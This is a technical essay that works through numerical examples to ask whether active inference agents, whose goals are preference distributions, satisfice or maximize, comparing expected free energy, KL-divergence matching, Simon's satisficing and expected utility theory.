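# Do agents with preference distributions satisfice or maximize?

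## Goals as distributions, and what it means to satisfice

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that developed in neuroscience, mostly through the work of Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London. Researchers use it to model how people and animals make choices, and some use it to build robots and learning programs. The theory describes an agent's goal as a preference distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible outcomes with most of the probability on those the agent favors. The agent looks for actions whose predicted results resemble that distribution. In standard decision theory, by contrast, an agent maximizes a number, such as a utility or a reward.

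An agent that makes the logarithm of a probability as large as it can is a maximizer, even if that probability comes from a preference distribution. Still, an agent that tries to keep its sensations in a familiar range, as a body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees, seems different from one that accumulates as much of some good as it can. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) accept both points in *Active inference*, which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect reward. They write that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution, so in a sense the contrast is false. Yet an agent that matches a distribution should spend time in each outcome in proportion to its preferred probability, while a reward maximizer would try to spend all its time in the best one.

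What such an agent does with the distribution therefore determines whether it satisfices, meaning that it settles for what is good enough, or maximizes in a different notation. The answer has some practical importance. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) recommend the approach for engineering work in which a mistake could be catastrophic, such as robot-assisted surgery, partly because they expect it to produce cautious decisions.

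### How an active inference agent scores a plan

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, begin from survival: a living thing has to keep its sensations within a hospitable range. Body temperature makes a convenient example. An agent has no direct access to its own core temperature. It has a feeling of warmth, or a reading on a thermometer, and from this outcome it must infer the hidden state that produced it. For that it relies on a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and outcomes that specifies how the first give rise to the second. (A "belief" in this literature is just a probability distribution of this sort. It need not involve conscious thought.)

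When the agent plans, it considers a set of policies, each a sequence of actions. For each policy, it uses the model to predict a distribution Q, which gives the probability of each outcome if it follows that policy. It then compares Q with the preference distribution C. The policy's expected free energy G combines this comparison with one other term, and lower values are better.

The designer usually supplies C. For body temperature, it might be a bell curve that peaks at 37 degrees. Sajid and colleagues derive C from a utility function U by making C proportional to exp(U). Only differences in utility then affect C, so adding five to the utility of every outcome leaves it unchanged. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on a single state, from soft goals, which spread it over several.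 They also allow a different distribution for each time step, which gives the agent a sequence of intermediate goals. They think the field has paid hardly any attention to how to choose C, although C encodes all of the agent's preferences.

The comparison between Q and C uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL[Q||C] = Σ Q(o) ln( Q(o) / C(o) )

The divergence of the predicted distribution from the preferred one is the average, weighted by predicted probability, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's predicted probability to its preferred probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

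Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiker on a cold hillside carries a thermometer with two possible readings, normal and low. The hiker's C puts 0.9 on normal and 0.1 on low. The predicted probabilities of normal and low are 0.5 and 0.5 if the hiker stays put, and 0.8 and 0.2 if the hiker walks to a hut.

Hillside: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.2939 + 0.8047 = 0.5108

Hut: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444

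The hut comes much closer to what the hiker prefers. The order of the two distributions matters, because reversing it to KL[C||Q] changes the hillside's divergence from 0.511 to 0.368. With Q first, the divergence is largest for policies that are likely to produce outcomes C makes rare. If C gave a low reading a probability of only 0.001, the hillside's divergence would rise from 0.51 to 2.76 nats, and it would grow without limit as that probability approached zero. This is why the agent steers away from outcomes it strongly disfavors, which is the caution that Da Costa and colleagues (2024) claim for the theory.

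In active inference, KL[Q||C] is called risk. The term covers any mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes, dangerous or not, so its meaning differs from that in ordinary speech or economics.

The other term in G is ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the outcome would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. It is the entropy of the outcome given the state, −Σ P(o|s) ln P(o|s), averaged over the states the agent expects to be in. If the cold on the hillside has ruined the thermometer, so that it shows either reading with equal probability whatever the hiker's core temperature, the ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.693. If the thermometer reads correctly nineteen times in twenty in the hut, the ambiguity there is only 0.199. (With a five-in-six chance that the core temperature is normal, this reliability gives the predicted 0.8 above.) Da Costa and his co-authors give the example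 of someone who has dropped their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where a glance will show whether the keys are there.

Adding the two terms gives G = 0.511 + 0.693 = 1.204 for the hillside and 0.044 + 0.199 = 0.243 for the hut. The agent assigns each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G), which gives the hut about 72 percent.

Authors differ on whether C ranges over outcomes, as in this example, or over hidden states. Torresan and colleagues define it over states. Da Costa and colleagues show in their 2020 synthesis that risk over states equals risk over outcomes plus a correction, which they take to be close to zero. The correction measures how far the agent's beliefs about the state, after seeing the outcome, would differ from the beliefs its preference model implies. A hiker who cares about thermometer readings will mostly act like one who cares about core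 temperature, but only the first has reason to be satisfied with a thermometer stuck at 37.

### Expected utility, and the option that is good enough

The standard theory took its modern form in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered choices between lotteries, which are sets of prizes with a probability attached to each. Suppose an agent can rank all lotteries, and its ranking has no cycles. Suppose also that a small enough chance of any prize, however good or bad, can be offset, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses their order. Then one can assign each prize a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary.

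The theorem allows a utility function of any shape. Utility can keep rising, as people imagine it does for money, or level off, or peak at 37 degrees and fall on either side. An expected utility maximizer therefore need not be greedy in the everyday sense. If the hiker gives a normal reading a utility of 1 and a low reading 0, the hut has an expected utility of 0.8 and the hillside 0.5. The hiker wants only to be warm, but is still a maximizer because they would choose a policy with an expected utility of 0.81 over the hut.

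One part of G, the expected logarithm of the preference distribution, already has this form. The 2024 paper calls it extrinsic value and treats maximizing it as equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Whether the agent as a whole maximizes expected utility depends on the rest of G.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, thought the standard theory of rational choice was too demanding. Schilirò (2018) characterizes the rationality Simon attacked by two assumptions, that people have consistent preferences and that they maximize. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) explains that the chooser must assign a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, be able to rank any outcome against any other, and, for the expected-value rule, also know the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such computations in choices of any complexity.

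Simon proposed simplifying the pay-offs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called that boundary the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The chooser first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an option whose possible outcomes are all in that set. If the options come up one after another, the search ends at the first that qualifies. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move would also force mate, and needs to find only a good move, not the best one. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and the procedure reduced the lines he needed to examine to fewer than a hundred.

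The same method works for goods that have no common measure. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness can set a minimum for each without deciding how much pay a better climate is worth. If no option qualifies, the chooser lowers the aspiration level or searches for new options. If good options are easy to find, the chooser raises the level. In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon named this behavior "satisficing" and argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize.

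Simon anticipated the objection that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both prices are very satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse one before seeing the next, and that a two-valued pay-off may be a fair approximation when each extra dollar is worth much less than the one before. Simon didn't claim in either reply that the seller has no use for another $9,000. His seller stops at $16,000 because of how offers arrive and what the search involves, and would take the larger sum if both were offered at once.

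An agent that follows a stopping rule may still be maximizing. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. It equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the last day the seller has to take any offer, and the average offer is $15,000. So on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000, and the same reasoning puts the first day's threshold at $16,250. This seller looks like a satisficer because they take the first offer above a threshold, but the threshold comes from maximizing expected revenue. Simon's ordinary seller doesn't know the probabilities, so they start with a high price and adjust it by feel.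 An observer who sees only the sales may be unable to tell the two sellers apart. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, distinguishes them by definition: an agent satisfices if it searches for an alternative that meets an aspiration level and does not optimize.

### Homeostasis and bounded rationality

Two other ideas appear alongside satisficing so often that writers confuse them with it. The first is homeostasis, the regulation of some quantity around a set point. Going past the set point is harmful, as when body temperature rises to 39 degrees, whereas a price far above the house seller's aspiration level does no harm. A homeostatic agent can also be as exacting as any maximizer. For example, a regulator might use all its available power to reduce a deviation from a hundredth of a degree to a thousandth. When active inference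 researchers describe their agents as maintaining homeostasis, they are describing where the preferences peak, not how hard the agents work to reach that peak.

The second idea is bounded rationality, which concerns limits on deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for a wide range of descriptive and normative accounts that depart from perfect rationality, including Simon's satisficing. The phrase "bounded rationality" isn't in Simon's 1955 paper and first appeared in 1957, according to the editors' introduction to the Competition Policy International reprint. Simon later distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, so those goals are all one needs to know about the agent. Procedural rationality concerns the deliberation that leads to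 a choice.

Active inference also has a procedural shortcut. The number of possible action sequences grows rapidly as the agent plans further ahead, and the 2020 synthesis describes a way to prune them. Once a policy's expected free energy climbs far above that of the best policy, the agent stops evaluating it and treats it as almost impossible. This saves a lot of computation without changing what the agent wants. Similarly, a chess program with a thousandth of its rival's computing power still plays to win. Conversely, an agent with unlimited time and a perfect model of the world could want only one sound roof.

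### Five tests

"Satisficing" thus covers several properties that need not occur together. Five tests separate them.

1. Does more of a good thing stop mattering? Past some level, extra warmth or money should no longer improve the agent's score. A set point passes this test, and so does a utility function that levels off.

2. Is the agent indifferent among acceptable options? Faced with two policies that are both good enough, it should have no reason to favor the slightly better one.

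3. Does it stop short of seeking certainty? Suppose a policy already gives a 95 percent chance of an acceptable result, and further effort would raise that to 99.9 percent. An agent that passes can leave the remainder alone.

4. Does it stop searching once it has a good option? This concerns procedure. The agent should leave the other options unexamined, where a maximizer with free computation would go through them all.

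5. Does it stay near some default behavior? An agent might hold close to its habits, or to what a trusted person would do, even where a stranger course of action scores higher. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions, aim at this property.

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. A thermostat with a very fine sensor passes the first, because it is not set to produce more heat than the set point requires, but fails the second, because it treats 37.0 degrees as better than 37.1. The seller with the calculated acceptance price stops searching at the first offer above that price, but still prefers more money. Even Simon's original rule does not pass every test. It treats all satisfactory options alike, but accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. Someone following the rule would therefore reject a 95 percent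 chance of a satisfactory outcome and keep looking for something safer, at least until their aspiration level came down.

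## Matching a distribution versus maximizing its expected logarithm

An agent with a preference distribution C can use it in two ways. It can favor policies whose outcomes have high probability under C, or it can try to make its predicted distribution Q the same as C, unlikely outcomes included. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, name these aims the evidence objective and the divergence objective:

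Evidence objective: maximize Σ Q(o) ln C(o)

Divergence objective: minimize KL[Q||C]

In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model gives to the data. Here C stands in for the model and the agent's expected outcomes for the data. The evidence objective is therefore the expected log preference, which Da Costa and colleagues call extrinsic value. The divergence objective is called risk in active inference.

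### The entropy term

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the divergence splits into two sums:

KL[Q||C] = Σ Q(o) ln Q(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o)

The entropy of Q, written H(Q), is −Σ Q(o) ln Q(o). It measures how spread out the predicted outcomes are, from zero when one outcome is certain to ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. Substituting it gives

KL[Q||C] = −H(Q) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o)

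An agent that minimizes the divergence therefore maximizes the expected log preference plus the entropy of Q. If ln C(o) is the utility of outcome o, this sum is expected utility plus a bonus for spreading probability across outcomes. No assignment of utilities to outcomes can reproduce this bonus, because entropy is a property of the whole distribution.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues had already derived this equation, with the same definition of utility, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013). They note that a classical utility theory would need an ad hoc addition to get the entropy term. In a companion paper, *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues derive both expected utility and bonuses for exploration from the same starting point.

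Millidge and colleagues also rewrite the evidence objective as minus the divergence minus the entropy. They conclude that an agent with this objective tries to match C while keeping its possible futures narrow. This description can mislead, because the divergence contains the entropy with the opposite sign, so the entropy terms cancel and the expected log preference has no term for spread. The agent concentrates on its favorite outcome only because an average of log preferences can't exceed the largest of them.

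### An agent with a dial

Suppose C assigns probability 0.9 to outcome A and 0.1 to outcome B, and the agent can set the chance of A anywhere from 0 to 1. The log preferences are −0.105 for A and −2.303 for B.

| Chance of A | Expected log preference | Entropy of Q | KL[Q\|\|C] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.215 | 0.199 | 0.017 |
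| 1.00 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

With the evidence objective, the agent turns the dial to 1, because each percentage point of probability it moves from B to A adds 0.022 to the expected log preference and nothing offsets the gain. With the divergence objective, it stops at 0.9, where the risk is zero. Raising the chance of A above 0.9 reduces entropy by more than it increases the expected log preference, so the risk grows, reaching 0.105 nats at 1.

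The second agent stops short of certainty, as a satisficer might, but it aims for an exact probability. If it found the dial at 0.95, it would turn it down to 0.9, doubling the probability of its less preferred outcome. Millidge and colleagues think such matching could explain why people often choose options in proportion to each option's probability of reward.

Without the dial, the agent could choose only between A for certain and B for certain. Both policies would have zero entropy, and the risk would be 0.105 for A and 2.303 for B, so an agent with either objective would choose A. The two objectives also agree on a menu of any length if every option has a certain outcome. They can disagree only when some policies lead to a wider spread of outcomes than others.

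They also treat the scale of preferences differently. To connect C with reward, Millidge and colleagues use a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an outcome depends exponentially on its reward. They print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the best-rewarded outcome the least preferred, although their text describes the opposite. The intended form is

C(o) = exp(β r(o)) / Z

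where r is the reward, β is the sharpness and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives ln C(o) = β r(o) − ln Z. The evidence objective is then β times the expected reward, minus a constant, so the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer whatever positive value β has.

Under the divergence objective, the sharpness β sets the weight of reward relative to entropy. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, a sharpness of 2.197 produces preferences of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Doubling the sharpness changes them to 0.988 and 0.012. An agent with the evidence objective keeps its dial at 1, while an agent with the divergence objective moves its dial from 0.9 to 0.988. The unit of utility is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it matters under the divergence objective because the agent adds utility to an entropy measured in nats. As C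 becomes very sharply peaked, the best choices under the two objectives converge.

Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation with continuous outcomes. The preference distribution was the sum of two bell curves, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4. The predicted distribution also consisted of two bell curves, whose means and variances the program could adjust. Under the evidence objective, the predicted distribution collapsed into an extremely sharp spike at the highest point of the preference distribution, whereas the divergence objective made it match the whole preference distribution almost exactly.

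The highest point is near 4, because the narrower curve is taller. But the curves have equal areas, so the spike misses a region around 1 that holds about half of the preferred probability. The divergence objective also penalizes spikes much more on a continuous scale than it did with two outcomes. A bell curve centered on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have a risk of about 4.3 nats, and each further tenfold narrowing would add 2.3. If the program had reproduced the narrower curve and left out the other, the risk would have been only about 0.6.

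The simulation has no environment to constrain the agent. The program could freely choose Q from a set of distributions that included C, so the divergence objective was bound to produce a match. The result illustrates the equations, but it doesn't show how closely a robot or an animal could match real outcomes to a preference distribution.

### What the agent gets from spread

The effect of the entropy term is clearest when the agent likes several outcomes equally. Suppose C puts 0.25 on each of four chocolate bars. The expected log preference is −1.386 whatever the agent eats, so under the evidence objective the agent is indifferent between eating the same bar every day and rotating among all four. Under the divergence objective, eating the same bar every day has a risk of 1.386 nats, while an even mixture has none. Schwartenbeck and colleagues offer this as a reason why people care more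 about variety when buying chocolate than when buying a car. Entropy determines the choice when the options have similar utilities, but expected utility determines it when one option is clearly better.

In this case, the evidence objective does better on the second of the five tests, indifference among acceptable options, because its agent doesn't mind which bar it gets. The other agent has no favorite bar, but it has a favorite distribution of bars and will work to bring it about.

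Millidge and colleagues were mainly interested in curiosity, which they trace to the same term. When outcomes depend on a hidden state, their entropy has two parts. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the outcome. The rest is noise, which active inference calls ambiguity. On the hillside, where the hiker's broken thermometer shows either reading at random, the entropy is 0.693 and all of it is noise. In the hut the entropy is only 0.500, but 0.302 of that is information about core temperature. The divergence objective counts both parts equally, so its entropy term favors the hillside, where the hiker would learn nothing.

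Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes agents with the evidence objective as reaching their goals while learning as little as possible. This makes them sound more averse to information than they are. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) examines a similar claim about expected utility, using a T-shaped maze, a standard test in the field. One arm of the maze gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. The agent has two moves, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the reward. An agent that guesses has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while one that looks at the cue first gets 1. An expected utility maximizer that compares whole plans therefore goes to the cue first. It seeks information when doing so will improve a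 later choice, and the entropy term adds a reason to seek information even when it won't improve anything.

The entropy term also doesn't make an agent cautious. Kuhn imagines a paraglider at the foot of two mountains with a chasm between them. One mountain is 1 km high, and the path up it succeeds with probability 0.6. The other is 1.5 km high, and its path succeeds with probability 0.4. Failing on either path means falling into the chasm, which has a reward of zero. Both paths have an expected height of 0.6 km and an entropy of 0.673. If log preference rises in proportion to height, an agent with either objective is indifferent between the paths. An expected utility maximizer whose utility rises more slowly at greater heights prefers the safer path. If utility is the square root of height, for example, the expected utilities are 0.60 for the safer path and 0.49 for the other.

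Kuhn concludes that expected utility may do better here than active inference if the aim is to avoid danger. The difference comes partly from how he builds C. If log preference were proportional to the square root of height, the active inference agent would also take the safer path, because in both theories the caution comes from the curve that relates height to utility.

A bonus for spread can even work against caution. Suppose the paraglider has a third option, a hill 0.6 km high that it is certain to reach, and one kilometer of height is worth one nat of log preference. With the evidence objective, the agent is indifferent among all three routes. With the divergence objective, it ranks the hill 0.673 nats behind either mountain, because a certain outcome has no entropy. The hill would need to be about 1.27 km high to rank equally with paths that end in the chasm 40 or 60 percent of the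 time. A designer can prevent this by making the chasm much less probable in C relative to the other outcomes. A factor of six would be enough for the agent to choose the hill. The low preference for the chasm would then protect the paraglider, while the entropy term would still favor the mountains.

### Maximization as description length

An argument from outside neuroscience helps show how little the distribution itself changes. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, makes it in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He proposes that an agent optimizes the world when it shortens the world's description in a particular code.

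Efficient codes give common things short descriptions. Morse code, for instance, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If outcomes follow a distribution C, the best code uses −log₂ C(o) bits for outcome o. If they follow another distribution Q instead, the average description length in that code is −Σ Q(o) log₂ C(o), which is called the cross-entropy. This is the expected log preference with the sign reversed and measured in bits instead of nats, so minimizing the average description length is equivalent to the evidence objective.

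In the dial example, a code designed for C uses 0.152 bits for A and 3.322 bits for B. The average description takes 0.152 bits if A always happens and 0.469 bits if A happens nine times in ten, which is its probability under C. An agent that wants short descriptions therefore turns its dial to 1.

Wentworth shows that the translation also works in reverse. For any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, let C be the distribution proportional to exp(αu) for some positive α. An agent that maximizes expected u also maximizes the expected logarithm of C, because the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary. Every expected utility maximizer with finitely many possible outcomes therefore has a preference distribution in this sense, including one that wants as much as possible of a single thing.

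In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem that arises with infinitely many outcomes. If utility rises by one with every paperclip and there is no limit to their number, the values of exp(u) add up to infinity and can't form a probability distribution. Wentworth suggests capping the number of paperclips, comparing outcomes under that cap, and then letting the cap rise.

Because C must add up to one, the agent can't prefer ever more paperclips without limit, but it can still prefer an enormous number. With a cap of a million paperclips and α equal to 1, C puts 63 percent of its probability on exactly a million and another 23 percent on one fewer. With the evidence objective, the agent would try to make a million every time. With the divergence objective, and enough control to match C perfectly, it would fall short of a million by about 0.6 of a paperclip on average. The bonus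 for spread does change the result, but by too little to matter to someone worried about how many paperclips the agent makes.

One passage in Wentworth's post also seems to put him on the divergence side. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of Q plus KL[Q||C], so he describes a utility maximizer as making the world more predictable and bringing it close to the model C. If the agent can't change the entropy, it can only minimize the divergence. Wentworth adds that we can always make the entropy fixed by including more variables in the description of the world. His example is a choice between flipping a coin and rolling a die. In the enlarged description, both always happen and the agent chooses which result to use, so the entropy is the same either way.

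Applying the device to A and B turns matching back into maximizing. Suppose a wheel spins regardless of what the agent does and shows A nine times in ten. The agent can take A outright or accept whatever the wheel shows. If C covers only what the agent receives, accepting the wheel's result has a risk of zero, and taking A has a risk of 0.105. Now let C also cover the wheel's result, with no preference about what the wheel shows. Both policies then have an entropy of 0.325, because the wheel spins in either case. The risk is 0.473 for taking A and 0.693 for accepting the wheel's result, so the agent takes A every time. The only change is that C covers one more variable; the agent has the same preferences about A and B and still minimizes a KL divergence.

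An agent whose goals are stated as a distribution can still maximize. The entropy term separates matching from maximizing, and it has an effect only when the agent's policies differ in how widely they spread the outcomes that C covers.

Whether active inference agents have this term in full depends on what they can observe. Kuhn shows that when an agent observes states directly, its expected free energy is exactly the divergence objective. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), which proposes an alternative framework based on matching, instead describes active inference as maximizing the probability of inputs. It attributes the difference to the entropy that remains in the inputs once the hidden state is known. That entropy is zero when each state can produce only one observation, as in Kuhn's case.

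## What a standard active inference agent computes when it chooses

An active inference agent scores each policy by G, the sum of risk and ambiguity. The risk term includes a bonus for policies whose predicted outcomes are spread out, and the ambiguity term offsets part of that bonus. The agent then needs a rule for choosing among the scored policies. Whether it matches its preference distribution or maximizes depends on both the score and the rule.

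### The bonus for information

Suppose the agent has preferences over observations. Write H(o) for the entropy of its predicted observations and H(o|s) for the ambiguity. Then

G = risk + ambiguity

G = −H(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) + H(o|s)

G = −Σ Q(o) ln C(o) − [H(o) − H(o|s)]

The difference in brackets is the information gain, or mutual information, between the hidden state and the observation. Subtracting the ambiguity removes the part of the entropy that is only noise. An agent that minimizes G therefore maximizes its expected log preference plus its expected information gain. It is rewarded for a wide spread of outcomes only where it would learn something about a hidden state from them.

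Da Costa and colleagues call the information term intrinsic value and note that it equals this mutual information. *EcoNet* (2025), which uses active inference to control household energy, labels the other term "expected utility".

The entropy term alone favors sending the hiker to the hillside, where the thermometer is broken, but the information term favors the hut, because only a reading taken there would be informative.

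The bonus depends on how the designer models chance. For example, a fairground machine gives a large prize half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent can either play or take a small prize for certain. The agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.6 to the large prize, 0.3 to the small one and 0.1 to nothing.

In one model, a drum inside the machine is set to win or lose before the agent plays. The setting is a hidden state, and the result reveals it. In another model, there is a single state, "having played", which produces either result with equal probability, so the chance is noise in the observation. The agent predicts the same results with the same probabilities in both models.

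| Option | Minus expected log preference | Mutual information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize for certain | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Machine, result set in advance | 1.407 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Machine, result as noise | 1.407 | 0 | 1.407 |

If a hidden setting determines the result, playing earns a bonus of ln 2, or 0.693, and the agent chooses the machine. Ambiguity is zero in this case, so G equals the risk and the agent scores the lottery as a matcher would. If the result is noise, the bonus disappears and the agent takes the small prize, as an agent with the evidence objective would. In intermediate models, where the setting determines the result only most of the time, the agent switches to the machine once the result matches the setting in about 81 percent of plays.

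The agent has no use for what it learns. If the drum resets at random before every play, the agent collects the full bonus each time, even though knowing the last setting doesn't help with the next one. If the drum is stuck in one position, the first play reveals that position and later plays earn no bonus.

Da Costa et al. describe versions of the theory in which the agent learns its model and also values information about the odds. Suppose the agent treats the result as noise but initially considers every probability of winning equally likely. The first play gets a bonus of 0.193 nats for what it would reveal about the odds. After ten wins and ten losses, the bonus for another play has fallen to 0.022 nats, so the agent has become nearly a pure maximizer of expected log preference.

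### Choosing among policies

If the agent knows exactly which outcome each policy will produce, G is −ln C(o) for that outcome, so the agent ranks its policies as a maximizer would.

The frequencies of the agent's outcomes might still match its preference distribution, because of how it turns scores into choices. It uses the softmax function to give each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G). If a policy is certain to produce an outcome, exp(−G) is exp(ln C), which equals C. If there is one such policy for each outcome, the policy probabilities therefore equal the preference distribution. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that samples a policy from these probabilities obtains the first outcome 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. An agent with the same preferences, predictions and scores that always takes the most probable policy obtains the first outcome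 every time.

Sampling reproduces C only in special cases. If two policies lead to the preferred outcome and one leads to the other, the preferred outcome has a 95 percent chance. If one policy leads to the preferred outcome and two lead to the other, that chance falls to 82 percent. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how many policies the designer has listed for each outcome, even though its preferences haven't changed.

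An agent that samples also leaves some chance of failure, but for a different reason than a satisficer does. A satisficer can accept a small chance of failure because the result is good enough. The sampling hiker stays on the cold hillside 28 percent of the time even though it rates the hut as better, so it would probably not suit someone who wanted a cautious agent.

Published schemes tend to take the best option. In the 2020 synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues, the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with a given action, then selects the action with the highest total. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the standard scheme and compares it with a newer one, sophisticated inference, in which the agent plans on the assumption that it will also choose well later. That agent gives a positive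 probability only to actions with the lowest expected free energy, so it samples only to break ties. The agent in *EcoNet* likewise selects the policy with the lowest score.

Always taking the most probable action fits poorly with how the 2020 synthesis derives the softmax rule. Its appendix solves for probabilities over policies that would, on average, bring the agent to its preferred distribution of states. That average includes the randomness of the agent's own choices. Always taking the most probable action removes that randomness, so when outcomes are certain, the agent no longer reproduces the preferred distribution.

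The standard scheme can also pass over the best plan. Suppose the hiker reaches a fork in the path. The left branch leads either to a good hut, with a G of 0.5, or to a bog, with a G of 3. The right branch leads to two ordinary shelters, each with a G of 0.9. The hiker can choose freely at each stage, so the best plan is to turn left and go to the hut. But the exponentials add up to 0.656 on the left and 0.813 on the right, so a hiker following the scheme turns right. The scheme favors the branch with more decent continuations, even though the hiker could turn left and avoid the bog. It departs from maximizing here because it adds up the alternatives on each branch, not because it applies a standard of good enough.

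### Precision and habits

Many active inference models add a precision parameter γ, which multiplies G inside the softmax, so the probability of each policy is proportional to exp(−γG). If each policy leads with certainty to a different outcome, the policy's probability is proportional to the probability of its outcome under C, raised to the power γ.

For preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, a precision of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A precision of 0.5 lowers the preferred outcome's probability to 75 percent, and a precision of 2 raises it to 98.8 percent. At a precision of zero, the agent chooses uniformly at random. As precision grows without limit, sampling approaches always choosing the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues interpret precision as the agent's confidence in its choice of policy and link it to dopamine.

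When outcomes are certain, precision and sharpness have the same effect on a sampling agent. Doubling either one squares the preference distribution and rescales it so the probabilities add up to one. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell an agent with high precision and mild preferences from one with low precision and strong preferences.

When outcomes are uncertain, increasing sharpness makes reward more important relative to information, whereas increasing precision scales both together. For example, an agent with a precision of 1 chooses the machine whose drum is set in advance over the small prize with a probability of 62 percent. Raising the precision to 4 increases this to 88 percent. Quadrupling the sharpness instead makes the small prize the better option, because the difference in expected log preference becomes four times as large while the information bonus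 stays at 0.693.

Precision can affect even an agent that takes the most probable action. At the fork, a precision of 3 gives the left branch a higher total (0.223 against 0.134), so the agent turns left, toward the best hut. One very good continuation now counts for more than two fair ones.

A designer can also give the agent a prior over actions, such as a habit. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) gives the resulting weight of action u as p(u) exp(−G(u)), where p(u) is the action's prior probability. Suppose the agent has a 95 percent habit of taking the action that leads to its less preferred outcome. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the action leading to the preferred outcome has a weight of 0.045 and the other has a weight of 0.095, so the agent follows its habit even under the rule that takes the most probable action. This agent can pass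 the fifth test, which is whether it stays near some default behavior. But the default comes from the prior, and a designer could add the same prior to an agent that maximizes expected reward.

### Does G approximate either objective?

Expected free energy doesn't exactly match the evidence objective or the divergence objective, so Millidge and colleagues examine whether it bounds one of them. If −G could never exceed the expected log preference, an agent that raised −G would at least raise a lower bound on that expectation.

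Real agents often infer hidden states only approximately. Their errors add a term called the posterior divergence, the average KL divergence of the agent's approximate beliefs about the state from the correct ones. Including it gives

−G = expected log preference + information gain − posterior divergence

So −G is a lower bound on the evidence objective only when the information gain is no larger than the posterior divergence. An agent that infers accurately and still has something to learn violates this condition. It can improve its score while its expected log preference falls, as the agent does when it gives up the small prize to play the machine.

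Millidge and his co-authors expect the gap to close with experience. In a deterministic environment, an agent with a flexible enough representation of its beliefs should eventually have nothing left to learn and make no inference errors. Its expected free energy would then equal minus the expected log preference. On this account, active inference agents explore at first and later become reward maximizers. The machine with the randomly resetting drum is an exception because it never becomes deterministic from the agent's point of view.

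They also conclude that G is not a bound on the divergence objective in general. Their equation for the relation between the two is

KL[Q||C] = G + information gain − H(o)

From this they infer that G is an upper bound on the risk only when the information gain exceeds the entropy. But the equation implies that G is an upper bound when the entropy is at least as large as the information gain. With a finite set of observations and exact inference, this always holds, because ambiguity can't be negative.

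The bound can fail when observations are continuous, since the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. A thermometer whose error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees has an ambiguity of −0.88 nats, which puts G below the risk. The general conclusion therefore still holds, but not for the discrete models that much of the field uses.

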